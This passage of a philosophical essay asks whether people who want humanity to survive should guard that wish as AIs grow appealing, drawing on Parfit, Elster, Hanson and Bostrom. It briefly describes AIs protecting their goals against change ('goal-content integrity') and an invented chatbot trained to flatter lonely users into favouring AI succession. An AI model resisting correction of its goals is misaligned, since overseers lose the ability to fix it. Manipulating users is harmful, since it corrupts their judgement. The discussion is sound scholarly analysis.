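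Caviola also thinks people may treat AIs as they treat animals, caring for the companions they know and ignoring the many that work out of sight. That would limit support for AI rights even among people with AI friends.

People may resist AI rights more if someone forces the change on them, as the backlash against court-imposed same-sex marriage suggests. Lai found that about half (16 of 31) of the #keep4o posts that used words such as "forced" also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This fits the same pattern, though the numbers are small and don't show that being forced caused the appeals to rights.

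Most Americans oppose legal rights for AI, and so far the dispute doesn't follow party lines. Ortutay and Sanders report that Democrats and Republicans share many worries about AI, and that few people think either party handles it better. This could change quickly if one party took up AI rights and the other campaigned against them, because voters often adopt their party's position on questions they have not thought much about. The preference for a human future might then strengthen among one party's voters and weaken among the other's.

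## Should those who hold the preference guard it against change?

People who want humanity to survive may expect that wish to weaken, in themselves or in their grandchildren, as AIs improve. They could try to prevent this, for instance by avoiding AI companions or teaching children to put humans first. The usual argument for guarding a value this way comes from research on machines.

### Gandhi and the pill

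Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. As *Preference stability* explains, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would have this reason to refuse even if he didn't care about keeping his character pure.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the same reasoning to AIs. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving AI to burn books, the AI would work against everything it had wanted, so it has a strong reason to protect its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, because an agent should readily change its instrumental goals when it learns something new.

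Both describe exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or a taste for revenge so that nobody dares to attack it. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

Applied to humanity's survival, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nora wants humanity to last for its own sake.
2. If she stops wanting this, she will do less to protect humanity.
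3. Humanity will then be less likely to last.
4. So she has a reason now to go on wanting it.

The third step is true of Gandhi's victims but barely true of humanity, because Gandhi himself would do the killing, whereas Nora has almost no influence on whether humanity survives. It would be silly for her to give up a ten-year friendship with an AI to protect a wish that makes so little difference. The head of an AI company has more influence and so has a better reason to be careful.

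The argument is also stronger for whole populations. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years if most people want it to, and a 70% chance if most people don't care. Anyone who wants humanity to last then has good reason to care what schools teach and how companies design AI companions.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rational agents must preserve their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it. But they argue that an agent who drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time it stops pursuing the goal, it no longer has it. For example, Ronya intends to eat cake whenever someone offers it, but she abandons this goal on Monday night. When she turns down a slice on Tuesday, she isn't failing at anything she is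 still trying to do.

One critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting a necessary step.

The critic seems right about wishes like Nora's. Ronya may want cake only while she feels like eating it, so she loses nothing when that desire passes. But Nora wants humanity to last, not merely to satisfy whatever wishes she happens to have. If she stopped caring and humanity then died out, what she now wants to prevent would have happened.

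A commenter put the difference in mathematical terms. Let *u*<sub>0</sub> measure how good a situation is by an agent's present values, and let *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on measure it by the values the agent will have at later times. If *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, … are the situations to come, one kind of agent tries to maximise

*u*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *u*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …

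and another kind tries to maximise

*u*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *u*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …

The first agent guards its values. The second would gladly take a pill that made it want whatever was going to happen. If it expected humanity to die out, it would try to want that.

### Why people let their values change

Most people guard some values and not others. A recovering alcoholic avoids bars, but few people refuse to read novels or make friends for fear of changing what they care about. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children. They expect to love the child for its own sake, and they don't treat this as a threat to their present values. He suggests that they may want to become someone who loves another person in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the love with it. He also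 suggests that people often don't know exactly what their final values are, and that some want to change values that conflict with each other.

New parents also rarely lose much that they valued before. They still love their friends and their work, though they have less time for them. Gandhi's pill would turn him against the people he had wanted to protect. A new love for AIs would be more like the parents' case if the person still loved humanity, and more like the pill if it made them want humans out of the way.

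Carlsmith describes how far guarding values against change could go if nothing limited it. Some people who worry about AI believe that a very powerful agent with values even slightly different from ours would create a future that is worthless to us. But other people's values also differ slightly from ours, and so will our own after we read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. Someone who took the belief to its limit would trust only their present self with the future. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this view to anyone, but thinks the assumptions lead toward it unless something else limits them. One limit is that almost nobody will ever have that much power, and in ordinary life people with somewhat different values can share a city without ruining it for each other.

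### If you will change your mind later, why not now?

The reader who imagined the superforest also challenged critics of successionism. In fifty years, the reader suggested, people might know an AI so wise and kind that they would rather have it continue after them than have children. The reader asked critics why, if they expect to reach that view themselves without being tricked or addicted, they shouldn't adopt it today.

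With beliefs, this is often good advice. Suppose a medical test tomorrow will leave you either 90% or 30% sure that you have an illness, and you think the two results equally likely. You should then be 60% sure today. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, explains the principle behind this, called Reflection, as treating your future self as an expert. In symbols,

*P*<sub>1</sub>(*A* | *P*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) = *x*) = *x*,

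where *P*<sub>1</sub> is your confidence now and *P*<sub>2</sub> is your confidence later. If you learned that you would later be 90% sure of *A*, you should be 90% sure of it already.

The reflection principle fails when the future self is not an expert. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines that a blow to the head tomorrow will convince you that the Earth is flat, which is no reason to believe it today. Van Fraassen (1995), who proposed the principle, acknowledges that critics also raised cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would cloud his judgement. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, therefore describes it as a principle about learning and other favourable changes. The reader's challenge excludes trickery and addiction for the same reason.

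But a similar principle for preferences can fail even when the later preference is reasonable. Harman (2009), in *“I’ll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, states roughly that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. Harman then describes a fourteen-year-old who is wondering whether to conceive a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness will be reasonable, but she should still wait.

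The same reasoning also supports waiting, which suggests that something is wrong with it. If she waited, she would love the child she had later and be glad of that choice too. Her gladness would probably come from loving a particular child, who doesn't exist yet, so it need not reflect any knowledge about when to have children that she lacks now.

Something similar may be true of people who come to love AIs. In fifty years Nora's granddaughter might love several AIs and so be glad that AIs will inherit the Earth. If humanity had never built such AIs, she might be equally glad that the Earth would pass to her grandchildren. Nora can't work out what to prefer now from either prediction.

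Her case would be different if she expected to learn something. Suppose she thinks that scientists will probably show that AIs are conscious, and that this would remove her only objection. She should then already be fairly confident that AIs will be conscious, and object less. Even so, she would have reason to accept only AIs that met her conditions, not whatever AI companies built next.

The challenge also depends on what it means to get a value right. Realists about value can say that if a person's present and future selves disagree about humanity's value, one of them is wrong, just as when two people disagree about whether the Earth is flat. A wiser future self could then be an expert on humanity's value. For an anti-realist, the two selves may simply care about different things. The reader asks about people who expect to believe "correctly" that AIs should succeed them, but anyone who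 thinks that this future belief will be correct already accepts that AIs should succeed them.

### Parfit's nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who tries to guard his values against change. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". Years later he asks her to let him revoke the document, and she refuses.

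Parfit thinks the wife can reasonably see herself as bound to the young man, who no longer exists to release her from her promise. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the older man really is a different self, the young one had no right to give away his inheritance. On Parfit's view, people can make promises only for themselves. Twenty years would probably have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. If the older man has kept most of his memories and character, he may be similar enough to the young one to release her.

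If today's governments reserved the Earth for humans forever and appointed guardians sworn never to allow an amendment, Beck's objection would be stronger, because the law would bind people who really were different from those who made it. The young nobleman at least gave up an inheritance he expected to receive himself.

However, the wife also has reason to refuse for the peasants' sake, because they will need the land just as much when her husband no longer cares. If that is why she refuses, it doesn't matter which of his selves has authority over the other. Likewise, a law to protect humanity might be justified because it protects people whom a later majority wants to sacrifice. That would be a good reason to forbid killing or sterilising anyone, but a weaker reason to forbid a peaceful ending that everyone alive had chosen.

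### How to tell learning from corruption

The nobleman assumed that any loss of his ideals would be corruption. He might have changed his mind because he learned that the peasants wanted something else, such as wages and schools. Anyone who guards a value needs some way to tell corruption from a change of mind based on new information.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists improvements that could make a change of mind count as progress: knowing more, having more time to consider arguments, and understanding oneself better. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might discover that they did so out of bitterness towards the people who wear them. Nora might find that she had warmed to AIs mostly because she was angry with friends who had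 stopped calling.

The table applies five tests to three invented cases. In the third, a company has trained a chatbot to flatter its users and to praise AI succession.

| Test | Gandhi takes the pill | A slaveholder reads a former slave's memoir and turns against slavery | The chatbot wins over a lonely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did accurate information cause the change? | No | Yes | No |
| Was the process free of manipulation? | No, the pill bypassed his judgement | Yes | No |
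| Would he have welcomed the new value beforehand? | No | No | No |
| Is he glad of it afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could he still change back? | Only with an antidote that he would not want | Yes, if he met better arguments | Perhaps, if he stopped using the chatbot |

Only the first two tests clearly separate the memoir from the other cases. Asking whether a person would approve of the change afterward is too lenient, because Gandhi would be glad he took the pill once it had made him a murderer. Asking whether they would approve beforehand is too strict. The slaveholder would have rejected his new opinion as firmly as Gandhi rejects the pill, so he would never have read the memoir if he had guarded against every value he disliked.

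In a better version of the forward-looking test, people approve or reject the method of changing a preference rather than the result. The slaveholder might agree beforehand that listening to people who know about slavery is a good way to form an opinion of it, but Gandhi would not agree that swallowing chemicals is a good way to decide whether to kill. Most people who want humanity to last could accept their grandchildren revising this wish after learning the truth about AIs and arguing about it freely, but they would object if the wish disappeared because a company had found that affectionate chatbots sell well.

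A reversible change isn't necessarily an improvement, but reversibility limits the damage if it isn't. Nora could spend a few months away from the AI and see whether she still held her new opinion. This would test the effect of the AI's daily company, but not the effect of what she had already come to believe.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they cannot have what they first wanted. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but people can also stop wanting something whose merits they still recognise.

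Some people may come to accept humanity's replacement much as the agent takes a pill to like whatever is coming. Kulveit lists the idea that nobody can stop AI among those that relieve discomfort. A programmer who feels sure that AIs will take over might find it less painful to decide that humans were never worth much.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning partly by whether the preference reverses when the options change. If the fox found a ladder and at once thought the grapes delicious, the obstacle had probably shaped his opinion. Likewise, if governments agreed on a reliable way to keep AI under control and the programmer soon began hoping for a human future again, the earlier acceptance was probably adaptive. Researchers could test this on a small scale by telling one randomly chosen group that replacement is almost certain and another that people can easily avoid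 it, then asking both how bad it would be.

Elster allows that people, unlike the fox, can make peace with something unavoidable by deliberately shaping their wants, as Stoics try to do. Someone with a fatal illness may decide to stop longing for old age without pretending that old age is worthless. Similarly, a person could accept that humanity will probably end and still think it a great loss.

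Accepting humanity's replacement is riskier when the outcome is not yet settled. If enough people stop resisting because they think replacement is inevitable, they make it more likely, even though they might have prevented it.

The same suspicion applies to the wish for humanity to continue. Humans have never been able to choose another kind of civilisation, so perhaps people love this one because they have had no alternative. If so, the arrival of conscious, friendly AIs would be the first test of how much they prefer it.

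### Do descendants' values always drift?

Robin Hanson thinks guarding values over the long term is neither possible nor fair. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson argues that human values have already changed enormously. Most people today don't worship their ancestors' gods, and they care less about family lineage and more about romance. Hanson explains many of these changes as adaptations. For example, foragers acquired farmers' values when they took up farming, and wealth has since allowed some forager values to return. He expects our descendants to adapt to their circumstances too, whatever we want them to value.

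As for fairness, he asks why our descendants should not get to choose what they become, as we did. Our ancestors took the risk that we would turn out differently. He also compares the future of AI to that of computers. If people in 1960 had tried to decide what all later computers could be, they would probably have decided badly.

The AI researcher Katja Grace answered that deeper values, such as enjoying life, have changed much less than fashions and customs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that an ancient Greek or Egyptian visiting our world would see much good in it after the first shock, and would come to agree with many of our values on reflection. Hanson doubted both claims. He said that the ancients cared less about happiness than we do and that much about modern life would have bothered them.

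The dispute matters less for humanity's survival than it appears. None of the changes Hanson lists made people want humanity to end. Someone who wants humanity to last can let descendants drop almost every other value, as long as they keep this one or at least don't act against it. Guarding one value is much easier than guarding a whole way of life. It may still be impossible for a million years, but people could reasonably try for a century or two.

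Trying to stop all change could be dangerous. In Faggella's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt. A society that kept its ancestors' values unchanged might be unable to cope with a new disease or a changed climate.

Carlsmith thinks we should worry about future humans too if their values would horrify us, and he concludes that such drift would be a reason to exert more control over the future. That follows, but it doesn't show how much control would be fair. Few people object when parents influence their children by teaching them, setting an example and deciding where they grow up, but many would object if parents could fix their children's adult values before birth.

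One of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, as Hanson (2025) summarises it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. This premise applies to humans too. But we have seen humans in many circumstances, and almost everywhere some people have wanted children and cared for them. We have no comparable record for AIs that no longer depend on us.

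### Keeping the choice open

Descendants can choose for themselves only if they exist and nobody before them has made the choice irreversibly. If they should have that choice, the case for delaying any handover to AIs is stronger. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a human future has 100 units of value, a future of flourishing AIs has 150, and a future of unconscious machines has 0, and there is an 80% chance that our AI successors would flourish.

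- If humans never hand over, the result is worth 100.
- If they hand over now, it is worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 = 120 on average.
- If they first find out what the AIs are like and then choose the better future, it is worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140 on average.

So even people who value only welfare and think a handover would probably be good should wait if the loss from waiting is less than 20 units.

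Barnett's objections concern two assumptions in this calculation. One is that humans would choose well. Suppose that they make the right choice with probability *q*, whatever the AIs turn out to be like. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × [150*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] + 0.2 × 100*q* = 80 + 60*q*.

This is more than 120 only if *q* is greater than two-thirds, even if nothing is lost by waiting. Barnett thinks the argument arbitrarily favours the human species' values by trusting humans with the decision. But someone has to decide, and handing over now would also be a human decision, made with less information. If people are bad at choosing, they may also have misjudged the 80%.

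The other assumption is that waiting does little harm. Barnett denies that delay is neutral, because people whom advanced AI might have kept alive would instead die of old age and leave the world to younger humans.

This is a serious harm, but it comes from delaying medicine, not from delaying handing control to AIs. Humans could use AIs to search for treatments while keeping control of governments, armies and the AIs themselves. Far fewer people would then die because of the wait, and people could keep studying whether AIs are conscious. The two delays are harder to separate if only AIs powerful enough to take control could find the treatments. In that case, someone with ten years to live and someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years could agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to wait.
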